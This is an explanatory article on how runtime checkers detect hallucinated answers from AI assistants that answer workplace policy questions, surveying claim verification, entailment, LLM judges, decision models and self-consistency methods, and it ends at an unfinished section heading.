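# Can a runtime checker catch a model's factual errors about workplace policy?

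## How does a policy assistant produce a wrong answer?

A policy assistant is an AI system that answers employees' questions from the employer's documents, such as the staff handbook, the leave and pay policies and the code of conduct. A large language model writes each answer by repeatedly predicting the next word. Such models sometimes produce fluent statements that are false or that the documents don't support, which researchers call hallucinations. A wrong answer about leave or pay can lead someone to plan time off they don't have or give up money the employer owes them.

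A runtime checker is a program that tests each answer after the model has written it and before the employee reads it. Nobody has written the right answer in advance, so the checker has to work from the question, the model's answer and the policy passages it was based on.

### From the handbook to the answer

Policy assistants generally use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A language model learns from mostly public text, which does not normally include a company's internal handbook, and handbooks change. A RAG system therefore looks up relevant passages when a user asks a question and gives them to the model along with the question.

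Before anyone asks a question, software extracts the text from the company's PDFs, Word files and web pages, splits it into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, and stores them in an index. An embedding model computes a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each passage, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions.

When a question comes in, the system computes a vector for it too, then ranks the passages by how close their vectors are in direction to the question's. A common measure is cosine similarity, (q · p) / (|q| |p|), where q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. The value approaches 1 as the two directions converge. Many systems add a keyword search, because vector search can miss an exact term such as the name of a form. The system puts the highest-ranked passages into a prompt as the source text, along with the question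 and an instruction to answer only from those passages. The model then writes its answer.

Each of these steps can introduce an error. Splitting can leave a rule in one passage and its exception in the next. Ranking favours passages that resemble the question, even if they are not in force or don't apply to the person who asked. Nothing enforces the instruction to stay within the passages, so the model may fill a gap with something it learned in training.

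The runtime checker comes last. *HalluciNot* (Paudel, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for company use that takes the question, the supplied documents, the model's response and a threshold between 0 and 1. It returns a score for the whole response and picks out the sentences that score above the threshold. It doesn't need access to the internals of the model that wrote the answer, so an employer can use it with a commercial model. The employer can then withhold a flagged answer, attach a warning or send the question to the HR department.

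Because a checker runs after retrieval, it receives only the few passages that retrieval selected, not the rest of the handbook. It has the employee's start date, location and contract type only if the employer supplies them or the employee mentions them.

### One question, five wrong answers

Suppose an employer's current handbook gives 6 weeks' paid parental leave to employees with less than 12 months' service and 16 weeks to everyone else. The old handbook, still in the company's files, gave everyone 12 weeks. An employee with 8 months' service asks the assistant how much paid parental leave they get. The right answer is 6 weeks, but the assistant could get it wrong in at least five ways.

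| Answer | Error | How it came about |
|---|---|---|
| "20 weeks" | Contradiction | The source text contains the current rule, and the answer conflicts with it. |
| "16 weeks" | Dropped condition | The answer repeats the main figure and leaves out the 12 months' service. |
| "12 weeks" | Outdated source | Retrieval returned the old handbook, and the answer reports it accurately. |
| "6 weeks, plus unused sick leave" | Unsupported addition | The first half is right. Nothing in the source text mentions sick leave, and the employer has no such rule. |
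| "8 weeks" | Retrieval failure filled from the model's memory | Retrieval returned only the instructions for applying, and the model supplied a plausible figure from its training. |

Researchers have long studied contradictions and unsupported additions in language models' output. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) uses the standard names for them. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one adds something that the source can neither confirm nor refute. An addition can be true. In the survey's example, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which may well be accurate but isn't in the supplied text. If a policy assistant adds a claim about unused sick leave, the employee can't tell from the answer whether it is true.

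A dropped condition is harder to spot, because "16 weeks" is in the handbook. The structure of company documents makes this error easy to commit. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that carry out office tasks under a company's rules, using handbooks that experts adapted from real policies. The HR handbooks run from 33 to 115 pages, and their rules depend on one another across sections. For example, a procedure in section 12 may require an authority defined in section 4 and a deadline set in section 9. If the service requirement for parental leave is in a general chapter on eligibility, retrieval has to return that passage as well as the one that mentions 16 weeks.

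The same test also creates situations in which a model could rely on an outdated source. The company files that Panavas and colleagues assembled include stale versions of documents and, in two of the 65 tasks, a superseded copy of the handbook. In some tasks, a later instruction from the handbook's author legitimately overrides the written procedure, so even the current handbook can be the wrong source to follow. These tasks test agents doing work, and they don't measure how often a question-answering assistant would pick the wrong version. They do suggest that it is optimistic to assume a clean archive with one valid copy of each rule.

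The wrong answers "20 weeks" and "8 weeks" sound equally confident to an employee, but a checker has different evidence against each. The source text for the "20 weeks" answer contains a figure that conflicts with it. The source text for the "8 weeks" answer contains no figure, so the only sign of an error is that nothing in the text supports the answer.

### Grounded and correct

An answer is grounded if the source text supports it, and correct if it matches the rule that applies to the person asking. Grounded answers are usually correct, but an answer of "12 weeks" that comes from the old handbook is grounded and still wrong. Comparing the answer with that handbook will not reveal the error.

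The reverse also happens, when a model gives a correct answer that the retrieved text doesn't support. Suppose retrieval returns only the application instructions and the model still writes "6 weeks", which is correct. A working checker will flag the answer as ungrounded.

Paudel and colleagues sort the statements in a company assistant's answers into four kinds, according to where their support lies. Some rest on the supplied documents, and some are common knowledge, such as the location of the Louvre. Others are what they call enterprise knowledge, which covers facts particular to the organisation, including company policies, that may be true even though the supplied documents do not contain them. The rest are innocuous remarks, such as "I'd be happy to help", that make no factual claim. A checker that demanded support for every sentence would flag these too. For enterprise knowledge, they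 propose further training the checker's underlying model on the company's own material, but their experiments cover only supplied documents and common knowledge, so the category closest to workplace policy remains untested. Further training could also leave the checker out of date, since a model trained on last year's handbook would check answers against last year's rules.

### Measuring a checker

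A checker fails when it lets a wrong answer through (a miss) or flags a right one (a false block). The catch rate is the share of wrong answers it flags, and the false-block rate is the share of right answers it flags. The base rate is the share of answers that were wrong before checking.

In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) used RAGTruth to test a checker that their company sells. RAGTruth is a collection of model-written text in which people labelled whether the source supports each claim. A claim is one statement that can be true or false by itself. Of 16,371 claims, 1,269 were unsupported. The checker caught 90.8 percent of those and kept 84.9 percent of the supported ones, so it missed roughly 117 unsupported claims and wrongly rejected roughly 2,280 supported ones.

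| | Checker flags it | Checker passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | 1,152 (caught) | 117 (missed) |
| Supported claim | about 2,280 (false blocks) | about 12,820 (passed) |

The checker catches 1,152 of 1,269 unsupported claims, or 90.8 percent, but it also flags about 15 percent of supported claims. Just under 8 percent of all claims are unsupported. Because supported claims outnumber unsupported ones by almost twelve to one, about two thirds of the flags fall on supported claims. That share depends as much on the base rate of unsupported claims as on the quality of the checker.

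Published figures need some interpretation before they can be applied to a policy assistant. Research papers use several names for the catch rate. Hobbs and Hinson call it the true-negative rate because they treat supported claims as the positive class, while Paudel and colleagues treat hallucinations as the positive class and report recall. The labels also record whether a claim is supported, not whether it is correct, so a faithful quotation from an outdated handbook would count as supported in the table.

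The error rate also depends on whether it is counted per claim or per answer. An answer usually contains several claims, and one bad claim is enough to make it wrong. If each claim had an independent 7.75 percent chance of being unsupported, an answer with five claims would have a 1 − 0.9225⁵ chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, or about 33 percent. Real errors tend to cluster in the same answers, so the true figure would probably be lower, but the rate per claim would still understate the rate for answers with more than one claim.

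An employer also can't take its base rate from a research collection. In the data that Hobbs and Hinson used, the unsupported share runs from about 8 percent in RAGTruth to 77 percent in REVEAL, a collection built to test step-by-step reasoning. Those proportions depend on how researchers chose their material and which models wrote it. To learn its own base rate, an employer would need people who know the policies to mark a sample of its assistant's answers.

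### How often models go beyond the text they are given

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, publishes the most widely cited running count of them. According to Hobbs and Hinson, its table of 22 October 2026 listed hallucination rates between 6.5 and 19.2 percent for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6 percent, lower than all four, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1 percent, compared with 7.0 percent for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

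Vectara gives each model more than 7,700 articles, one at a time, and asks for a short summary that uses only the information in the article. The articles cover subjects such as law, medicine, finance and sport, and the longest are about 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Vectara's own detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the published hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. Articles that the model declines to summarise are not counted.

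These rates are only a rough guide to policy questions. Policy answers would be safer in one respect, because a summary of a whole article has many chances for error, while an answer about parental leave may contain only two claims. But the leaderboard always supplies the right article, so its rates don't include errors caused by failed retrieval or an outdated source. The model is also instructed not to infer anything, whereas the employee with 8 months' service needs it to apply a general rule to their own case. Vectara found higher rates on longer and more technical texts, and a benefits policy is closer to a technical manual than to a news story.

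The detector's errors also affect the measured rate. If a share p of summaries contain unsupported claims, and the detector has catch rate c and false-block rate f, the measured rate is pc + (1 − p)f. If p is 5 percent, c is 90 percent and f is 5 percent, the leaderboard would show about 9 percent, nearly twice the true rate.

Results from another leaderboard, FaithJudge, show how much the rates depend on the test's set-up. FaithJudge includes question answering as well as summarisation, and it uses an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to decide whether the source supports a text. The selected results in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) range from 6.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7 percent for Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. GPT-4.1's rate is 11.9 percent, about double its rate on Vectara's table, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's is nearly the same on both.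 An employer using these rankings to choose a model could easily make a different choice depending on which one it used.

### The MyCity chatbot

New York City's MyCity chatbot is a well-documented case of an assistant misstating workplace rules. It answered business owners' questions about city regulations. Many of these questions concerned what employers owe their staff, though the chatbot was not an employer's own assistant. Mayor Eric Adams's administration launched it in October 2023 on Microsoft's AI service. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the city promised trusted information from more than 2,000 of its business web pages.

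In March 2024 The Markup, an investigative news outlet, and the local newsroom THE CITY published the results of their own tests of the chatbot. One of its answers was that an employer could take a cut of workers' tips, which is illegal. Jonathan Allen of Reuters reported another wrong answer, that no rules require employers to give notice of changes to staff schedules.

The tips answer shows how a chatbot can draw a wrong conclusion from accurate material. According to Futurism's *Fight City Hall*, the chatbot correctly stated the city's rule that employees must report their tips to their employer, then used "therefore" to conclude that the employer may keep a portion. The rule doesn't support that conclusion, because a duty to report tips gives nobody a right to take them. A check that only looked for shared words could have missed the error, since the conclusion reuses the rule's vocabulary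 of employers, workers and tips.

The city left the chatbot online and added a warning not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, and it answered yes. That same March, a city commissioner had told a panel that a case like Air Canada's "can't happen to government". Air Canada had been sued over its chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement refunds.

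The city later improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer. *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (The Markup, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable", put its cost at around half a million dollars and listed it among possible budget savings. By 4 February the city had taken it down, leaving a notice that the beta test had ended.

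## How does a checker compare an answer with the policy text?

Most checkers split an answer into claims, pair each claim with passages from the source text, score how well the passages support it, combine the scores and compare the result with a threshold. They differ mainly in how they score support. Others score individual words or the whole answer instead of claims.

Suppose the employee with 8 months' service asks about parental leave again. This time retrieval returns the current rule, and the assistant answers, "Yes, we offer paid parental leave. You get 6 weeks, and you can add any unused sick leave to that." A checker might extract three claims and give them these scores:

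| Claim | Support score |
|---|---|
| The employer offers paid parental leave. | 0.97 |
| An employee with 8 months' service gets 6 weeks' paid parental leave. | 0.94 |
| An employee can add unused sick leave to parental leave. | 0.12 |

The sick-leave claim scores low because nothing in the passages supports it.

### Splitting the answer into claims

Usually, a language model is prompted to split the answer into a list of individual statements. *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) takes this method from FActScore, an earlier system for checking long texts. Splitting helps because a score for a whole answer can hide one error among several correct statements. When Hobbs and Hinson tested their checker on summaries of news articles, it got 15 cases right that one of its component models got wrong when used alone. In eight of those cases, it succeeded because it went through the summary one sentence at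 a time and isolated a single wrong detail.

Splitting can also separate a rule from its condition. Suppose the assistant correctly answers, "Once you've completed 12 months' service you get 16 weeks, and until then you get 6." A careless split produces "You get 16 weeks" and "You get 6 weeks". The first is false for this employee, so the checker may block a correct answer.

A lost condition can also hide an error. If the assistant swaps the figures, so that new employees get 16 weeks and everyone else gets 6, a splitter might produce three claims that the handbook supports: "Some employees get 16 weeks", "Some employees get 6 weeks" and "The amount depends on length of service".

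Some checkers rewrite each claim so that it stands alone. A language model replaces pronouns and phrases such as "until then" with what they refer to, and keeps each condition with its rule, as in "An employee who has completed 12 months' service gets 16 weeks' paid parental leave."

The rewriting model also needs the employee's question. If the assistant omits the 12-month service condition and answers only "You get 16 weeks", the answer contains no condition to preserve. With the question, the model can rewrite the answer as "An employee with 8 months' service gets 16 weeks", which conflicts with the handbook. It is safer not to show the rewriting model the handbook, because the model might add the missing condition itself, and the checker would then approve a statement that the employee never received.

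### Pairing each claim with source text

A checker can compare a claim with all the retrieved passages or only with the closest ones. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that extracts names, numbers and noun phrases from an answer and selects one main stretch of evidence for each. A reviewer can then see which text a flag is based on.

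A single passage is often not enough when a handbook gives the 16 weeks in one section and the service requirement in another. Neither section alone shows that 16 weeks is wrong for someone with 8 months' service.

Passages can also conflict. If retrieval returns both the old handbook and the current one, the old one supports "12 weeks" and the current one contradicts it. A checker that keeps only the best match for each claim will pass "12 weeks". *FactReasoner* (2025) criticises earlier methods for assuming that retrieved passages don't conflict or overlap. Its own method uses a graphical model, a network of statements connected by probabilities, to calculate the probability that each claim is supported. This approach can account for the conflict, but it still needs other information to determine which handbook is in force.

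### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier takes two texts, here a policy passage and a claim, and estimates whether the passage makes the claim true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Developers train the classifier on pairs of texts already labeled this way. Given the current leave rule, a good classifier would label "20 weeks" a contradiction and the sick-leave claim neutral.

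Many of these classifiers are encoders, which classify text without generating any and can be small enough to run on an ordinary processor. They are usually trained on data that looks little like a conversation with a company assistant. In *Two-tiered Encoder-based Hallucination Detection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Wild*, Zimmerman, Tredup and colleagues (2024) trained small encoders on customer-service conversations from four large brands. They also had to handle small talk and questions. Their models outperformed existing methods, and they found that adding even a small amount of in-domain data to public datasets helped. An employer with a few hundred labelled HR conversations might see a similar benefit, though the researchers didn't test HR questions.

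### Small verifiers

Tang, Laban and Durrett trained MiniCheck (2024) on synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims. This small model matched GPT-4 at checking claims against documents. Later models of this kind include Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, IBM's Granite Guardian and FactCG.

Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) describe in *HalluGuard* how they built such a verifier. Bergeron works at a Luxembourg bank, and the team wanted a model that a company could run on its own machines. HalluGuard has 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than a general-purpose judge.

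HalluGuard's training data started as 86,024 web documents, which a large language model rewrote in 18 styles. The same model then wrote one claim for each document. Half the claims were supported by the document, a quarter contradicted it and a quarter added something that wasn't in it. Next, a large model and a very small one each classified every claim and wrote a justification. The researchers discarded cases in which the large model's label differed from the intended one, or in which two other models didn't both choose the large model's output as the better one. They then used the remaining 75,360 examples to train HalluGuard to prefer the large model's output.

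This method produces a lot of training data without human labelling, but the verifier learns the other models' standard for what counts as support. Each training claim also concerns a single document, while a policy answer may depend on two passages and the employee's start date.

HalluGuard returns a label, "grounded" or "hallucinated", and a justification that cites the document. Bergeron and colleagues deliberately use "hallucinated" for both contradicted and unsupported claims. An HR team might prefer separate labels, since a contradiction suggests that the answer is wrong, while a lack of support may only mean that retrieval failed to find the right passage.

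### Word-level detectors

Some detectors work without splitting the answer into claims. One is HaluGate, from vLLM, an open-source project for running language models. It takes the source text, the question and the answer as one input and labels each token in the answer as supported or unsupported. Its training data includes RAGTruth, in which annotators marked which words were unsupported.

HaluGate flags tokens whose score exceeds a threshold, 0.8 by default, and joins adjacent ones into a phrase. In vLLM's example, the source text gives the Eiffel Tower's construction dates as 1887–1889 and its height as 330 metres, but the answer gives 1950 and 500 metres. HaluGate flags the two wrong figures. An entailment classifier then compares each flagged phrase with the source text. It labels a contradiction as an error and a neutral result as unverifiable, and it drops the flag if the source text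 supports the phrase.

The second model, an entailment classifier, is necessary because token-level detection is weak by itself. According to vLLM, it misses nearly half of hallucinations, and a third of its flags are false. The classifier can remove false flags, but it can't catch errors that the first model missed, because it only receives the phrases that the first model flagged.

If an answer wrongly gives "20 weeks", a word-level detector only has to mark "20". A dropped condition is harder to catch because the answer has no words for it to mark. The detector would have to mark "16" by connecting it with the 8 months in the question.

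### Activation-based detectors

Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. Some detectors use the activations of the model that writes the answer, but an employer can't see these if it uses a commercial model over the internet. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, avoid this problem by running the source text, the question and the finished answer together through a second, small model whose activations can be read. The detector uses the activations of this second model.

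The most useful signal is attention, the set of weights that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. A model has many attention heads in each of its layers, and each head has its own weights. For each token i in the answer, Singh and colleagues compute

τᵢ = (1 / LH) × (the sum, over all layers, heads and source tokens, of the attention from token i to that source token),

where L is the number of layers and H is the number of heads per layer. The result is the average share of the token's attention that goes to the source text. The lowest value in the answer identifies the word that draws on the source text least.

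The method combines this with 17 other kinds of signal and trains a group of standard classifiers on 72,135 labelled examples from five datasets. Varying the size of the second model from 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters made little difference to the results.

The detector performed worse on a collection with longer source texts. Singh and colleagues attribute this to having cut every source text to 1,200 characters, or about 200 words, during training. The new texts averaged about 3,000 characters, and the passages behind a policy answer could easily be that long. Attention is also an indirect measure of correctness. If the assistant copies "16 weeks" from the handbook but ignores the service condition, the detector may measure plenty of attention to the figure even though it is wrong for the employee.

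### LLM judges

An LLM judge can work without special training, from a prompt that contains the source text, a claim and a definition of support. RAGAS, a tool for evaluating RAG systems, has a model split the answer into statements and judge each one, then reports the share that the source text supports. FaithJudge, the basis of the leaderboard described earlier, also gives its judge human-annotated examples of hallucinations.

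The result depends on the checker's instructions. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a judge, telling it to use only the supplied evidence and to reject a claim if any important part was missing, contradicted, wrong in its numbers or dates, too broad or embellished. Before publishing, they noticed that their instructions for a competing system listed wrong names as a reason for rejection, but those for GPT-6 Astra did not. They corrected the prompt and repeated the tests.

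Judges have known biases. According to vLLM, they tend to favour longer answers and text in their own style, and they can give different verdicts on identical input. By asking about one claim at a time and accepting only a fixed verdict, do Rosario and Atef limited the effect of length.

The employer also has less control when the judge gives a verdict without a probability. OpenAI doesn't release token probabilities for GPT-6 Astra, so the employer has no score on which to set a threshold. A developer could ask the judge to state its confidence in words, but Do Rosario and Atef don't accept that as equivalent to a probability the model computes directly.

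### Decision models

In September 2026 a company called TypeSafe released Jev, the first of what it calls System One models and others call decision models. A decision model takes some text and a question with a fixed type of answer, such as true or false, and returns a probability for each option, but it can't write sentences.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) explains how a decision model differs from an ordinary language model. A language model assigns a probability to each next token, so the probability of an answer such as "not supported" is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The probabilities of all the permitted answers can add up to less than 1, because the model might write something else. A decision model assigns probability only to the permitted answers, so their probabilities add up to 1.

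To check the parental-leave answer, a developer would supply the policy passages and ask Jev whether they support each claim. TypeSafe's *Introduction* recommends asking one narrow question at a time and combining the results in ordinary code, which suits a checker that has already split the answer into claims. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) reports that, according to TypeSafe's documentation, Jev can't count, compare dates or do arithmetic. This matters for leave rules, but a developer could have ordinary code work out whether 8 months is less than 12 and put the result into the question.

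Jev can approve an unsupported claim. In Do Rosario and Atef's test, it approved 23 percent of unsupported claims, while GPT-6 Astra approved 14 percent. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) notes that Jev's size, architecture and training data are not public, so outsiders can't easily investigate why it approved more. TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), writes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that Jev "can't hallucinate", which is true only in the sense that it can't return an answer outside the list.

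Competitors soon followed. In October, Microsoft released Microsoft-Decision-1, whose intended uses include verification (Smith, 2026, *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*).

The main attraction is low cost. In the table below, the times for HaluGate and GPT-4 come from vLLM and Jev's time comes from TypeSafe, so each developer is describing its own product. Do Rosario and Atef calculated the costs per 1,000 claims from token counts and list prices.

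| Checker | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HaluGate | 76 ms typically, 162 ms in the slowest cases | Runs on an ordinary processor |
| GPT-4 as a judge | 2–5 seconds | $0.01–0.03 per request |
| GPT-6 Astra as a judge | Not reported | $8.93 per 1,000 claims |
| Jev | 70–500 ms | $0.048 per 1,000 claims |

At these prices, checking 1,000 answers with three claims each would cost about $27 with GPT-6 Astra and 14 cents with Jev. For many employers, the delay may matter more than the cost. The assistant can't show its answer as it writes because the checker has to finish first, and a judge adds several seconds to the wait.

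### What a probability means

TypeSafe trains Jev to give calibrated probabilities. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, the policy text should support about 70 percent of the claims to which the model gives a 0.7 probability of support. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p, where p̂ is the model's probability and Y is 1 if the claim is supported.

Molas (2026) argues in *Jev can't be calibrated* that no vendor can promise calibrated probabilities for every customer, because calibration depends on the data as well as the model. Two employers could send Jev the same claim and get the same probability, even though their assistants make errors at very different rates. Molas recommends treating the output as a score and recalibrating it on the user's own labelled examples.

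Tests on other tasks support this caution. *Beyond Ranking* (2026) compared decision models with human judgements of search results and found that none of the models, including Jev, gave calibrated probabilities without adjustment. *Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently* (2026) compared ways of asking a question, such as true-or-false or a list of options, and found that the more accurate format changed between runs, even though the model's name stayed the same. An employer therefore can't assume that a checker will stay calibrated.

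A useful probability should also be lower when the model is likely to be wrong. Do Rosario and Atef tried sending a claim to GPT-6 Astra only when Jev gave its own verdict a low probability. This cut the cost to $2.92 per 1,000 claims with no clear loss of accuracy. But sending a similar share of claims at random worked just as well, so the saving came from using the expensive model less often, not from using Jev's probabilities to find its errors.

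### Matching numbers and dates

Many policy errors involve a number, and ordinary code can compare numbers without a language model. Jia and colleagues measure how far the numbers in a phrase from the answer agree with those in the evidence:

|N(s) ∩ N(e)| / |N(s) ∪ N(e)|

Here N(s) is the set of numbers in the phrase and N(e) is the set in the evidence. The formula divides the count of shared numbers by the count of distinct numbers across both texts combined.

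The current leave rule contains the numbers 6, 12 and 16. An answer of "20 weeks" shares none of them and scores 0. The correct answer, "6 weeks", scores 1/3, but so does "16 weeks". If the code ignores units, "12 weeks" also scores 1/3, because the rule mentions 12 months' service. The comparison catches an invented figure but can't distinguish the correct figure from others in the rule.

Jia and colleagues combine this measure with text similarity and with patterns that detect conflicting dates and numbers. They also test whether a match survives small changes, such as removing the strongest piece of evidence, because a hallucinated phrase can match the source text by coincidence. They use the results to train a single model that does the checking.

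Exact matching can also reject correct claims. An answer that mentions "one year" won't match a handbook that requires "12 months" unless the code converts the units. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, a rule for comparing numbers caught 29 unsupported claims that the checker would otherwise have confirmed, but it also rejected 107 supported ones.

### Combining the scores

After scoring every claim, the checker combines the scores into a verdict on the whole answer. The three scores in the parental-leave example, 0.97, 0.94 and 0.12, have a mean of 0.68. With a threshold of 0.5, a checker that uses the mean passes the answer, including the false statement about sick leave, while a checker that uses the minimum, 0.12, blocks the answer.

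A false claim lowers the mean score less in a longer answer. If the assistant added ten correct statements to the sick-leave claim, each scoring 0.95, the mean would rise to 0.87. Those ten statements wouldn't help an employee who relied on the false claim, so the minimum is the more sensible choice for policy answers.

However, using the minimum gives the checker more chances to block a correct answer. Suppose the checker wrongly flags 3 percent of supported claims. If its errors are independent, it has about a 17 percent chance (1 − 0.97⁶) of flagging at least one claim in a correct answer with six claims. To block only 3 percent of such answers, it would have to flag only about 0.5 percent of supported claims. The real figure could be somewhat lower than 17 percent because false flags may cluster in the same answers, as the assistant's own errors do.

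Kamelhar uses a score between the two extremes. He designed GSAR for reports on computer failures, and it gives more weight to claims with stronger kinds of evidence. With equal weights, and leaving out a category for valid alternative explanations, the score is

S = G / (G + U + ρX),

where G, U and X are the numbers of grounded, ungrounded and contradicted claims, and ρ is a penalty between 0 and 1. By default, the system accepts a report if S is at least 0.80, rewrites it if S is between 0.65 and 0.80, and starts a new investigation if S is lower.

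The parental-leave answer has two grounded claims and one ungrounded claim, so S is 0.67 and the system would rewrite it. But suppose the handbook expressly ruled out adding sick leave, contradicting the third claim. With ρ at 0.5, S would rise to 0.80 and the system would accept the answer. Unless ρ is 1, a contradicted claim lowers the score less than an ungrounded one. An employer using this formula would need a separate rule to block contradictions.

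Some checkers also combine several models' answers about the same claim. Hobbs and Hinson start with even odds that a claim is supported and multiply them by a factor for each model's answer, limiting the effect of any one answer. If two models each labeled a claim as supported and each answer tripled the odds, the odds would become 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. A contradiction counts only if it appears in two models' answers. This rule reduces false blocks, but it lets through some errors that the strictest model would have caught alone.

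### Setting the threshold and acting on a flag

Default thresholds are only starting points, because a score of 0.8 means different things in different checkers. In HaluGate, a high score means a word is probably unsupported, while in GSAR it means a report is well supported. An employer can choose its own threshold by having people label a sample of answers and seeing how many errors and correct answers each threshold would flag.

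Whoever chooses a checker's threshold should then measure its accuracy on a different sample of claims. When Do Rosario and Atef tested a threshold on the same claims they had used to choose it, they measured accuracy 1.7 percentage points higher than on claims they had held back. The difference came from fitting the threshold to chance features of one sample.

Commercial services can handle much of this process. Microsoft's *Enforce Runtime Groundedness Detection* describes a service that checks the assistant's answer against the source documents and reports which parts the documents support and which they don't. It can also return a corrected answer with the unsupported parts removed or rewritten. Developers can apply the correction silently instead of blocking the answer or sending it to a person for review. HaluGate can also just log the problem. If it has no source text for a factual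 question, it can mark the answer as unverified.

Automatic correction would work well for the sick-leave claim, because deleting it leaves the right answer. Correction is riskier when the source text is wrong. If retrieval returns only the old handbook, which gives everyone 12 weeks, the service could replace a correct answer of "6 weeks" with the outdated figure.

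## Can asking the model again expose a wrong answer?

Self-consistency methods ask a model the same question several times and compare its answers. The answers can differ because a language model chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. If the assistant says an employee gets 6 weeks of parental leave, then 16, then 10, at least two of those answers must be wrong. A checker can treat the disagreement as a warning without consulting the handbook or the model's internals.

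### From SelfCheckGPT to semantic entropy

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) introduced an early version of the method and tested it on 238 biographies written by GPT-3. It drew 20 more versions of each biography and scored every sentence by how well those versions supported it. Each extra sample helped, but less than the one before. Checking the sentences against a reference text often worked better than resampling, and an employer already has such a text in its handbook.

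Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reduced the disagreement to a single number. Counting different wordings would exaggerate it, because "6 weeks" and "You're entitled to six weeks" mean the same thing. Their method therefore groups the sampled answers into clusters by meaning. Two answers belong in one cluster if each entails the other in the context of the question. The method then calculates the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread across the clusters:

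SE = −Σ p(C) ln p(C)

Here p(C) is the probability of cluster C, and the sum is over all clusters. If the model's token probabilities aren't available, p(C) is the share of samples in the cluster.

Suppose the employee with 8 months' service asks about parental leave and the checker draws ten answers, seven of "6 weeks" and three of "16 weeks". The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61 nats, the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

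| Ten sampled answers | Entropy | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seven "6 weeks", three "16 weeks" | 0.61 | Right |
| Seven "16 weeks", three "6 weeks" | 0.61 | Wrong |
| Ten "6 weeks" | 0 | Right |
| Ten "12 weeks", from the old handbook | 0 | Wrong |

The entropy measures how much the answers vary, not which is right. A checker that blocks everything above 0.5 would block the correct "6 weeks" in the first row. It would also pass the last row, where the entropy is zero because a single cluster has p = 1 and ln 1 = 0. All ten samples in that row rely on the same outdated passage, so taking more would not produce a different figure.

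The grouping step can also go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some samples dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. Because the full date entails the year but not the reverse, the method put them in separate clusters and flagged a correct answer. Policy answers would often differ in this way. For example, "6 weeks" and "6 weeks at full pay" may both be right, but only the second entails the first.

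### Unstable errors and repeated errors

Researchers usually score these methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, while entropy calculated over wordings averaged 0.69.

Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only what they call confabulations, errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They say the method doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong. They also withheld the passages that came with some of the questions, because models that could read them made too few mistakes to study. A policy assistant normally has passages to read, so the errors it still makes may not be the kind the researchers tested.

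Later work has confirmed that the method detects errors that vary between answers but does poorly on errors the model repeats. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 extra answers to each trivia or science question and separated the errors that a model repeated every time from those that varied. Across four models, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the varying errors but between 0.36 and 0.54 on the repeated ones, often worse than guessing. That can happen because repeated errors have almost no entropy by definition, while some right answers vary a little.

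Tan and colleagues compared nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models and found that errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while errors that repeated stayed about as common or increased slightly. If the same holds for newer models, resampling will catch a shrinking share of their mistakes.

Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found that about 12 percent of the wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one question set were identical in all ten samples. They trained three small models to vary their answers more, which made the models more likely to contradict themselves when wrong. In the best case, AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.84. An employer can do this only with a model it can train, and the training would do little to catch errors from the old handbook, since a model can vary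 its wording and still report "12 weeks" every time.

### When every sample reads the same passage

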